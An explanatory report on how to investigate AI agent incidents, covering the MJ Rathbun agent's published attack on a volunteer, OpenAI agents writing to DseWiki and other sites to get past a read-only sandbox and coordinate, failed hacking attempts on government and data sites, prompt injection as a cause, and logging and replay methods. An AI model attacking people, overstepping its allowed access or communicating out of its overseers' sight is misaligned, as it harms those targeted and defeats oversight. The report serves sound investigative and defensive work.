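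This report classes the incident as directed use if someone told the agent to write the attack, and as human impersonation if a person wrote it while posing as the agent. If the agent acted on its own, the cause is model error, provided that the SOUL.md file did not amount to an order. A new employee given that file and told to fix bugs would probably not conclude that the boss wanted a personal attack on a volunteer, especially given the rule about not being an asshole. The file looks more like a contributing cause. Fabrication can be ruled out because the post was public and thousands of people read it.

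Shambaugh lists a good deal of evidence for autonomy, but much of it only makes impersonation less likely.

| Evidence | Agent or human author? | Autonomy or direction? |
|---|---|---|
| 59-hour run of activity | Strongly favours an agent | Hardly any help |
| Long, researched posts in quick succession | Favours AI writing | Hardly any help |
| AI-like style, unlike the operator's | Favours AI writing | Hardly any help |
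| Combative SOUL.md | Slightly favours an agent | Slightly favours autonomy, if genuine |
| Apology and no further attacks | Little help | Slightly favours autonomy |
| Six-day wait and anonymity | Little help | Slightly favours direction |
| Operator's denial | Little help | Little help |

The 59-hour run is the clearest example. Hardly anyone could keep up regular activity for two and a half days without sleep, but an agent can do so whether or not somebody has ordered an attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a run has a probability of 0.5 under both autonomy and direction and 0.005 under impersonation. It then favours either kind of agent over a human by 100 to 1, and leaves the odds between autonomy and direction exactly where they were. The operator could have sent an order at any point in those 59 hours. (Comparing the timing of many accounts can reveal more than one account's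 hours.)

The run makes it very unlikely that there was no agent at all, which is how Shambaugh defines the third explanation. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a person logged in to a real agent's account and added one post by hand.

The punctuation supports the same conclusion as the hours. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes, like those a word processor inserts, while the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that different processes produced them. But the same difference would appear if the operator had told the agent to write an attack.

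There is little evidence on whether the agent acted on its own or at its operator's direction, and most of it came through the operator. An operator who gave the order would deny it about as readily as one who hadn't. The agent commented that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but in the same discussion it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within an hour or two of the story spreading, which could suggest a profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely behind it.

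Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* came closer to concluding that a person directed the attack. It found an earlier post on the agent's blog that was an unfilled template, with gaps for a topic and a key insight, and inferred that someone had directed the agent to produce overheated posts. The operator later confirmed telling the agent to blog often, but that doesn't show that the operator ordered an attack. The template is about as likely whether the operator directed the attack or the agent acted on its own. If anything, it slightly supports the operator, since someone who reviewed posts before publication would probably have caught one with the blanks still in it.

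Shambaugh also splits the autonomous explanation into two versions. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md, or the agent may have gradually made it combative through its own edits. The spelling mistakes sound human, other lines sound like AI, and the operator does not know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared. Shambaugh suspects that both wrote parts of it. The file's version history would probably show who wrote what, which matters for blame, but it would not show whether the operator ordered this particular attack.

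### What a log of the operator's messages would add

Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. Suppose a log of everything the operator sent to the agent were found, and it contained no instruction to attack. It would be weaker evidence that the operator didn't order the attack if the operator could have edited it.

The calculation below starts from Shambaugh's odds. The probabilities of finding such a log under each explanation are invented for illustration.

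| Explanation | Before | Clean log, if unalterable | After | Clean log, if editable | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 75% | 0.95 | 98% | 0.95 | 83% |
| Direction | 20% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.6 | 14% |
| Impersonation | 5% | 0.02 | under 1% | 0.5 | 3% |

If nobody could have altered the log, an operator who ordered the attack would nearly always leave a trace of the order there. The 0.05 allows for an order sent some other way. Under impersonation there was no agent to send messages to, so a genuine log of this kind would hardly ever exist. Multiplying each starting probability by the figure beside it gives 0.7125, 0.01 and 0.001, which add up to 0.7235. Autonomy accounts for 0.7125 of that total, or about 98%.

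An operator who gave the order and could edit the log might have deleted the order from it. Some would not bother or would do it badly, so the probability that such an operator's log shows no order is 0.6 rather than 0.95. Someone impersonating an agent could invent the whole log. The three products are now 0.7125, 0.12 and 0.025, and the probability of autonomy rises only to about 83%.

A clean message log favors autonomy over direction by a likelihood ratio of 19 if its owner could not have altered it, but only about 1.6 if the owner could have. The first ratio is about 12 times the second. A tamper-evident log, which lets others detect later alterations, comes close to the unalterable case.

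An editable log is much more useful when it counts against the person who kept it, because operators have good reason to delete an order to attack and very little reason to invent one. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the log contains such an order is 0.05 if the agent acted autonomously and 0.4 if the operator directed it, so finding one favours direction by a ratio of 8 to 1.

The unalterable log must also be complete. If the operator could easily have given the order by voice, or by editing SOUL.md directly, a log of messages would not show it. If we therefore raise the probability of a clean log, given that the operator directed the act, from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability of autonomy falls from 98% to about 95%.

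### Objections to the method

The most common complaint is that the starting odds are somebody's opinion. Shambaugh's are, and he did not derive them from separate ratios for each item. He had also leaned towards autonomy before he saw the activity data. As evidence for impersonation, he cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A reader who thought GitHub resembled Moltbook would start with a probability of impersonation much higher than 5%, although Shambaugh points out that the 54% may include people prompting real agents.

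Good evidence makes disagreements about the prior matter less. Suppose a sceptic starts at 40% autonomy, 50% direction and 10% impersonation. With the unalterable log, the sceptic reaches about 93% autonomy, five points below someone who started from Shambaugh's odds. With the editable log, the sceptic reaches about 52%, and the two are still 31 points apart. If an investigator's conclusion depends mainly on the prior, it is sensible to say so and look for a better record.

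Double counting is harder to spot. An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if, under each explanation, finding one would not make the other more likely. The SOUL.md in the operator's statement matched one in the agent's own post, apart from some missing lines at the end, and Shambaugh counts this as evidence of autonomy. But the operator controlled the blog and could have arranged both. If each copy favoured autonomy by 3 to 1, treating them as independent would give 9 to 1, but the true ratio might be barely more than 3 to 1.

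The worked example has the same weakness. Shambaugh's 75% already accounts for the operator's denial, and an editable log from the same operator is partly the same evidence, so the 83% is probably too high.

Repeated coverage can make a case look stronger than it is in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists six reports, but four are Shambaugh's own posts and one is Ars Technica's retraction notice. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the incident to test 20 questions about whether anyone can be held accountable for an AI system, and conclude that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent attacked. That is a useful warning about the limits of the record, but their account of the incident comes from Shambaugh, so it adds no new evidence about the cause.

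The calculation also assumes that the true explanation is on the list. Shambaugh's three explanations leave out compromise, such as a prompt injection in a web page or another agent's post. Readers reported many such attempts on the agent's pages after the story had spread, but no known evidence shows that one succeeded before the attack. Compromise should therefore get a low but nonzero probability.

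Leaving out compromise affects the result. Suppose it starts at 5% and the other three explanations shrink in proportion. An unalterable log of the operator's messages would be as likely to be clean under compromise as under autonomy, so both get 0.95. Autonomy then ends at about 92%, and compromise, at about 6%, becomes the main rival. To tell those two apart, the investigator would need a record of what the agent read as well as what its operator wrote.

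In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed a murder conviction that rested partly on a shoe mark. The examiner had combined rough figures for the sole's pattern, size and wear into a likelihood ratio of about 100, but reported only "moderate" support and left out the calculation. The court held that the data on shoes were too uncertain for such a formula. It did not extend this objection to DNA, where examiners have much better statistics.

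Sallavaci later asked, in *Algorithms on Trial*, whether reporting evidence in this form infringes the presumption of innocence. ENFSI's division of labour partly answers this concern, because an expert who reports only the ratio does not assign a prior probability to guilt.

Two statisticians at NIST objected that a likelihood ratio is as personal as a prior, so a juror has no reason to adopt an expert's ratio. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, replied that nobody expects jurors to accept the figure unexamined, and that courts can and do question its basis. They still consider the ratio, accompanied by an explanation of how the expert reached it, the most informative summary of the strength of the evidence.

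The complaint in *R v T* is stronger for AI incidents than for shoe prints, because nobody has reliable figures for how often agents attack people unprompted or how often guilty operators edit their logs. But an investigator who writes "the agent probably acted alone" is also guessing at these figures, without showing readers the guesses. If the report states its estimates, a critic can change them and redo the calculation. For example, if 90% of guilty operators would produce a clean log, rather than 60%, the editable log raises the probability of autonomy only slightly, to about 78%.

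## Identifying an agent and its operator from public traces

An outsider without access to internal logs can still study what an agent leaves on other people's websites. The wiki in the hotel example has a public edit history, and its administrators may be willing to release the network addresses behind the edits. These traces help show whether a program or a person acted, and sometimes who ran the program. They rarely contain the operator's instructions, so they seldom distinguish model error from directed use. But an investigator must identify the operator before anyone can ask for the instructions.

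The value of a trace depends on how easily someone could have faked it. A prankster may want to pass off their own posts as an agent's, and a company's rival may want a stray agent to look like that company's.

| Signal | What it tests | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Posting intervals | Human impersonation, since few people can keep a machine's hours | Almost nothing for a person with a scheduling program |
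| Network addresses | Whose machines sent the requests, and so who the operator may be | Little for a rented cloud address, a great deal for one inside a particular company's network |
| Repeated strings | Whether activity on two sites has one source | Nothing once the string is public, nearly impossible before |
| Self-chosen names | Who the operator is | Nothing |
| Task content | What the agent was working on, and who might have set the work | Nothing if the task is public |
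| Reactions to outages | Who or what keeps the account running | High, because the faker has to respond to an event they did not plan |

### Regular timing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, claimed to be conscious and published manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this came from people.

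There was good reason to suspect the screenshots. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and the news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most popular screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Anyone who searched the site for those posts could have discovered that they were fabricated.

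For posts that did exist, Li relied on timing. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that also ran MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals of at least four hours for Moltbook. The agent then reads the site and decides whether to post. A person can also prompt the agent at any time. Li therefore expected agents acting alone to post at even intervals and agents prompted by people to post at uneven ones.

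Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. An account with four gaps of four hours each scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li calculated the score for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, ignoring comments because an agent can reply as soon as another user mentions it.

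| Class | Coefficient | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Under 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | Over 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Of the accounts he could classify, Li treated the two regular classes (15.3%) as autonomous and the two irregular classes (54.8%) as human-influenced. The second figure is probably the source of the 54% that Shambaugh cited when estimating the chance that a person had posed as MJ Rathbun. It is a share of classifiable accounts, not of all activity on the site. As Shambaugh suspected, it also includes people who prompted real agents, so it is a poor starting probability for impersonation.

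Li had no accounts of known type on which to test the method, so Li used a shutdown instead. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to Li. The site cancelled every agent's login token before it returned, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. If people were prompting the accounts with irregular timing, those accounts should have come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

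Li then looked for the first post in each of six viral episodes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency started with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from a mixed account with a score of 0.881, but Li also attributed that episode to people, because anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06% after the shutdown. Talk of "my human" followed a suggestion in the site's own instructions to agents. The evidence on claims of a secret language was mixed.

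This finding is weak evidence. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originating accounts, and only about 15% of accounts overall counted as autonomous. Four accounts picked at random would therefore include no autonomous one about 51% of the time (0.847 to the fourth power). Even assuming that people started every viral episode, the finding is only about twice as likely as it would be by chance, which puts it at the very bottom of the "weak" band on ENFSI's scale.

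A more serious problem with the method is that the shutdown itself may distort the scores. Suppose an agent posted every four hours throughout the fortnight of the study, except during the shutdown. It would have 71 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap, for a score of about 1.03. Li's thresholds would class this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. With only 20 gaps, including the shutdown, the score would be about 1.45. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing the shutdown. If the shutdown gap stayed in, it also undermines the test of who returned first, because any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular.

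An agent's own choices can make its timing uneven too. If it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats scores 0.71, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as regular. A person can also produce regular timing by writing a script that posts on a timer. The accounts Li called autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat allows only about six evenly spaced posts a day, so many of them must have run on some other schedule.

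Li's description of the shutdown is also inconsistent. The methods section dates it from 31 January at 17:35 UTC to 3 February at 13:25, which is about 68 hours. Elsewhere Li gives the start as 1 February, which would make the shutdown about 44 hours long if it began at the same time of day, so the methods section probably has the wrong date. If the analysis used 31 January, it left a day of posts out of the "before" group. Li also dates 101 comments by a group of spam accounts to 2 February, when the site was offline under either start date. Li's main argument is that human-run accounts returned first, but Li writes in another passage that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged".

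The search for origins used keywords, some as broad as "existence" and "awareness". The first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in fields including quantum computing and neuroscience, which may have been unrelated to the posts that became famous. Li also acknowledges that about 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify, that operators could imitate a heartbeat, and that the content of posts showed no significant association with their timing. Li finished the study in under three weeks with substantial help from AI tools and warns that "errors may remain".

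Timing is stronger evidence when it links accounts to each other. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the study. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median delay between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would rarely comment so close together, so one script probably ran all four. It is less certain that one person was behind them, because the comments varied more than a typical account's, which Li considers a possible sign of several operators. Long unbroken activity, like MJ Rathbun's 59 hours, is also better evidence of a program than a few evenly spaced posts.

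### Whose agents were on DseWiki

Hardly anyone doubted that programs had made the edits to DseWiki, the German programming wiki that agents used as a message board in 2026, but it was difficult to find out who ran the programs.

Nightingale, the research group that published the case on 4 September, searched for stray agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how the group asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of old web software an agent might be able to write to, and followed up its suggestions. They found edits on DseWiki beginning on 24 May. A moderator noticed and cleaned up some of them on 2 June. About 13,000 more followed in the week from 16 June. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, then resumed for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

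eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* puts the suspected agent edits on DseWiki at about 17,000 and the posts across all the sites examined at about 18,000, which may explain why news reports disagree about the total. The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). That is not a count of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

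*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". These names made OpenAI an obvious suspect, but alone they proved very little, because anyone can edit DseWiki and choose such a name, and a short script could produce thousands of them. Names would be stronger evidence if agents signed their requests with a key that their operator had published.

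Network addresses are harder to fake than names. A website sends its reply to the address a request came from, so the sender normally needs to control a machine at that address. Researchers found that 98.5% of the suspected edits to a German wiki came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which makes it very unlikely that they came from a crowd of pranksters on home connections. But Azure rents machines to anyone with a credit card, and The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes it only as infrastructure that OpenAI "sometimes runs on".

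The researchers also found related requests from ChatGPT-User, the tool that opens web pages for ChatGPT. Any program can put that name on its requests, so an investigator has to check that they came from an IP address OpenAI uses for the tool. Any customer who asked ChatGPT to open the page could have triggered a genuine request. Such a request is therefore fairly good evidence that someone was using an OpenAI product, but much weaker evidence that the user was OpenAI itself.

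The strongest evidence was a set of visits to the wiki from addresses that TechSpot describes as OpenAI-owned. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after these visits, which the researchers interpreted as OpenAI staff finding the agents and shutting them down. An outsider would find this sequence very hard to stage because it would require both access to OpenAI's network and control of the agents.

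When the report came out, one serious alternative was still that an outside customer had been running OpenAI's models on rented Azure machines. The customer's agents might have given themselves OpenAI names and used OpenAI's web tool. OpenAI might then have noticed the traffic, looked at the wiki and closed the customer's account, which would have stopped the edits just as suddenly. All four signals fit this explanation reasonably well because they identify the provider better than the operator.

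The messages' content helped a little in identifying the operator. The agents were answering timed research questions, some of which others had already answered, in an environment that was supposed to let them read the web but not write to it. This setup suggests a company was training or testing a model. OpenAI does this on a very large scale, but other companies also test agents built on its models. Reuters' unnamed sources, who said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, pointed more directly to OpenAI than anything on the wiki did.

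OpenAI settled the main question on 5 September, the day after publication, when it admitted that its agents had written to "several internet sites" and called the episode the "wiki incident", as NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reported. The admission is strong evidence because OpenAI would have had good reason to disown the agents if they belonged to someone else. The European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

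The acknowledgement does not establish that OpenAI's agents made all 17,000 edits, or who made the roughly 250 that came from outside Azure. The flurry in July was on a different topic and may have had a different source. Nolan notes that the company did not say in its statement when it discovered the agents or how much it knew, so the researchers' account of the shutdown is still an inference.

OpenAI also described the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents failed to follow human intentions. This is a claim of model error, and it is probably right. TechSpot quotes Nightingale's chief executive, Sydney Von Arx, as finding it "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* adds that the assigned task contained no instruction to collaborate. But outsiders know the task mainly from what the agents wrote about it, and only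 OpenAI has the full prompts, which are in its logs.

### Linking other sites to the same agents

Volunteers soon began reporting agents on other sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Investigators told Reuters that they had found strings of data or usernames from DseWiki on other sites, or had looked for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced the activity to Azure addresses. Everyone Reuters spoke to said there were more than ten sites, but their counts differed, and Reuters could not verify each claim.

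A long identical string is excellent evidence of a common source if it appeared on both sites before anyone had written about either. After 4 September, anyone could have copied such a string from the published data and planted it elsewhere. An investigator therefore needs a reliable date for the second copy, preferably from a server log or web archive that the suspected source does not control.

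Even a string meant to identify someone, such as an access key, can point to the wrong person. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. The requests contained the agents' queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key. The key identifies the person who registered for it, who may have had nothing to do with the agents. Fortune quotes a remark that almost anyone could get such keys and that some holders "did not guard them well".

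Transluce, a nonprofit research group, was more explicit than most about its confidence in each link. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a service that opens web addresses to check them for security threats. They found that agents looking for ordinary data had tried to hack three data providers, apparently without success. They tied the attempts against the site Data USA and an Australian health agency to the DseWiki agents, based on shared targets, tactics and timing, but did not claim the same link for the attempt against a University of New Mexico library.

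Much of the evidence linking these requests to the DseWiki edits was their timing. Thousands of similar requests had passed through the service since mid-April, and both the requests and the edits fell sharply on the same day. Two unrelated groups of agents could share a target or a tactic, but they would rarely stop on the same day unless someone had switched off both.

The link to Australia gained outside support on the day Cable and colleagues published, when the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think these intrusions probably overlap with the attempt they found. They are less sure about activity from November 2025, which was simpler and had little in common with the later requests except the kind of data sought. They also warn that the public records are incomplete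 because the service allows private scans.

In their next investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) counted more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. They matched these to a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment. The task content in the requests was unusually precise, with the codes for the right school year, type of harassment and states.

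More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning "oai", and 99.6% of those used the codes for this question. The match shows what the agents were working on but not who ran them, because anyone can download the test. The tag points to OpenAI, although anyone could have added it. In the example Cable and colleagues link to, the digits after "oai" can be read as a time 17 seconds before a web archive captured the page, so a program probably generated the tag as it sent the request. A forger would have had to add the tag in June, months before the public knew of these agents, and it is hard to see why anyone would have done so.

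Press coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Moon (2026) attributed the activity to OpenAI and used the word "infiltrated" in the headline, *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*. Four days later, Cable and colleagues described the attempt to hack the Department of Education as rudimentary and unsuccessful, and they had found no case in their data of agents reaching non-public information.

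Cable and colleagues were even more cautious about 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, most of them apparently part of a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The requests went through the same web archive as the American ones, at around the same time, and sought similarly obscure facts. Even so, they "do not confidently attribute" the requests to OpenAI. This seems right, because agents from different companies could easily arrive at the same tactics if they faced the same restrictions.

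Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists two investigations from October whose summaries end with "Model and operator unknown." One is about searches of historical newspapers. The other is about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, which agents were analysing to answer a question from the test Humanity's Last Exam. Another October post, about runs of public benchmarks, names the models: MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. A model's name narrows the search for an operator only slightly if thousands of people can use that model.

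Writing style may sometimes identify an agent's operator. Risky Bulletin's *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments* describes limited tests in which language models matched accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles with 99% precision. This means that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, but it does not measure how many accounts the models failed to match. An investigator could try the same method on an anonymous statement like the one from MJ Rathbun's operator. It would work only if the operator had written enough elsewhere under a real name, and an operator could probably defeat it by asking a chatbot to rewrite the statement first.

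## What activity logs must contain to separate model error from compromise

Investigators may be able to identify an agent's operator from public traces alone, but they usually need the agent's activity log to distinguish model error from compromise. The log is a time-ordered record of what the agent received, produced and did, and it is often enough to tell the two apart if it contains the right fields.

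### The fields and the questions they answer

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including the filters and the code around the model. For the deleted wiki entry, an investigator would need the following.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full text the model received, including web pages and retrieved documents | Did anything the agent read tell it to delete the entry? |
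| Source label on each passage | Did the text reach the model as an order, a tool's result or its own earlier note? |
| System prompt and its edit history | Did standing instructions encourage the deletion, and who wrote them? |
| Operator's messages | Did the hotel order the deletion? |
| Account, credential and login session | Did those messages come from the hotel, or from someone with its password? |
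| Tool calls and results | What did the agent request, and what did the tool do? |
| Filter decisions | Did a safety filter examine the planted text, and what did it decide? |
| Saved memory before and after | Did an instruction carry over from an earlier session? |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which system should the investigator test? |

The inputs are easy to neglect because a log of outputs already looks like a full account of events. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected complete records of 220 failed agent runs and asked an AI investigator to find the step responsible for each failure. It found the right step in 30% of cases with the complete record, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system. They also judged that developers could not reliably locate the cause of at least 21% of the failures in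 an older collection of logs that contained only outputs.

Many agents search a store of documents and add the best matches to what the model reads. The security blogger Fortuna, in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, recommends recording which passages the search returned, where they came from and how the search ranked them. A link alone is a poor substitute for the retrieved text, because the document may have changed since the search.

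The source labels matter because models treat the same words differently depending on where they seem to come from. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment on wrong claims in mathematics and logic problems. The same claim was labelled either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user or tool, and changing only this label shifted the rate at which models corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. A log that joins everything into one unlabelled text doesn't show where each part came from.

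Login records also help investigators avoid mistaking a stolen password for directed use. If a thief used the hotel's password to order the deletion, the message log would contain a clear instruction from the hotel's account. Only the session's network address, device or time might suggest that somebody else was typing.

Much of this material is private. Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report include a redacted log, the exact model and system version, and any settings that are harmless to disclose. The company would keep the full log, a history of changes to the system, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the incident for investigators who ask for them.

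### What logging software captures

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a convention for AI models that covers much of what the table lists. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 added fields for the system instructions, the messages a model received and the messages it produced; version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls; and version 1.40 added a record for retrieval. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists a field for the name of the model that generated the response, which may be more specific than the name the customer requested.

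An operator can follow OpenTelemetry's convention and still have very little to give an investigator. An earlier version advised software not to capture user input or model output by default. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives privacy as one reason operators must be able to turn this capture off. With capture off, the hotel's log might contain the time, the model's name and the number of words processed, but neither the planted text nor the order to delete.

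The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is marked "Development", and software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format unless its user chooses otherwise. Two companies that both use the standard may therefore have different fields in their logs. Neither format would include the edit history of a system prompt, because a record of one call contains only the prompt sent in that call, so the hotel would have to keep that history separately.

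Microsoft's incident responders describe the same conflict in their own work. Minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users, but they also remove the evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. Microsoft advises companies to decide before an incident how to balance protecting users with keeping evidence.

### Replaying the decision

Even a complete log may not establish the cause. Suppose it shows that the hotel's agent read a page containing the sentence "remove outdated listings below" and then deleted the guesthouse's entry. The sentence may have caused the deletion, or the agent may have ignored it and overwritten the entry by accident. An investigator can test this by replay, running the same model again on the recorded inputs to see whether it repeats the deletion.

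1. Choose the point in the run to start from, such as the call in which the model first received the suspect page.
2. Rebuild everything the model had at that point, including the source labels, tool descriptions, settings and model version.
3. Replace the real tools with imitations that return recorded or simulated results, so that the replay cannot delete anything.
4. Run the unchanged version many times and count how often the agent tries to delete the entry.
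5. Change one thing, such as the suspect sentence, and run it as many times again.
6. Compare the two rates.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that automates this kind of test. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, swap the model, or let the model choose again at a given step and continue from there.

Having the model choose again at different steps helps to locate the decision. Suppose the agent read the page at step 4, planned the deletion at step 5 and carried it out at step 6. Repeating step 6 would change little, because the plan is already in the text the model reads. Repeating step 2 might prevent the deletion, but only because the model would then also redo step 5. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again changes the outcome by more than chance, which here would be step 5. Shah tested the method on artificial examples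 with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is still unknown.

A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, researchers at Salesforce, froze a test environment at 24 points and restored copies whose hashes matched. They used a fixed program in place of a model, and tools that failed at random. The five copies from each point always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

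The replays differed from the original because the saved state omitted the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, the replays from all 24 states matched the original. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the fault, so an investigator should compare an unedited replay with the original log before changing anything. The differences did not affect the final result in any of the 24 states, but the program kept retrying until it succeeded, which a real agent might not do.

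### Why the same inputs can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Reusing the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence, lets the software repeat the same picks.

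Fixing the temperature and the seed does not guarantee the same output, because providers process many customers' requests together in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The batch size can change the order of the additions behind each prediction. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change as well.

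One standard system gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical prompts, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four comparable outputs matched the original, though they could not rule out that the company had ignored the seed. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched.

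A provider may also have changed the model, the system prompt or a filter since the incident while keeping the product's name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Someone who replayed an April conversation in June could be testing a different system, and a normal answer would be weak evidence of what happened in April. Investigators may therefore need the provider to keep the old version usable. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes, including visits to the company.

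Engineers have greatly reduced the slowdown that exact replay causes. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected them, and got identical output in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), that first version reduced throughput, the amount of text the system can process in a given time, by about 61.5%, and another team's later version reduced it by about 34%. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) suggested that such slowdowns may explain why companies had largely kept reproducible operation for debugging and verification. It proposed applying extra checks only to requests that need them, so a provider could make only some output reproducible, such as that of agents that can spend money.

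By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had greatly reduced the delay. The paper showed that changing only the load on an ordinary system changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its own system removed the effect of the batch and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes.

This requires the same hardware, software version and internal settings in both runs, so the log must record these too. It also works only if the provider was already running the system this way when the incident occurred. Otherwise, the investigator has to work with rates.

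### Calculating whether a document was necessary

Suppose the investigator replays the hotel agent's run 200 times with the suspect wiki page and 200 times with a clean version of it. The agent tries to delete the guesthouse's entry in 38 of the runs with the suspect page, a rate of 0.19, and in one of the runs without it, a rate of 0.005. (These numbers are invented.)

A provider that tried the prompt once or twice and reported that it "could not reproduce the problem" would have shown almost nothing, because the agent leaves the entry alone 81% of the time even with the suspect page. Even ten replays would produce no deletion about 12% of the time.

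The probability of necessity is the probability that the deletion would not have happened without the suspect text, given that it did happen with the text present. The two rates give a lower limit for it:

probability of necessity ≥ (rate with the document − rate without it) / rate with the document

Here that is (0.19 − 0.005) / 0.19, or about 97%.

Some of the deletions that occurred with the suspect page might have occurred anyway, but the replays without it suggest that such deletions occur in at most 0.5% of all runs. That is about one deletion in 38, so at least 37 of every 38 deletions depended on the page. The true share could be higher, because the page may also have prevented a few accidental deletions.

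The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The original run was a typical draw from the process that the replays reproduce, with the same model, settings and other inputs.
- The clean page differs only in the suspect text. Deleting a whole page might also remove the guesthouse's entry from view, so a harmless sentence of similar length is a better replacement.
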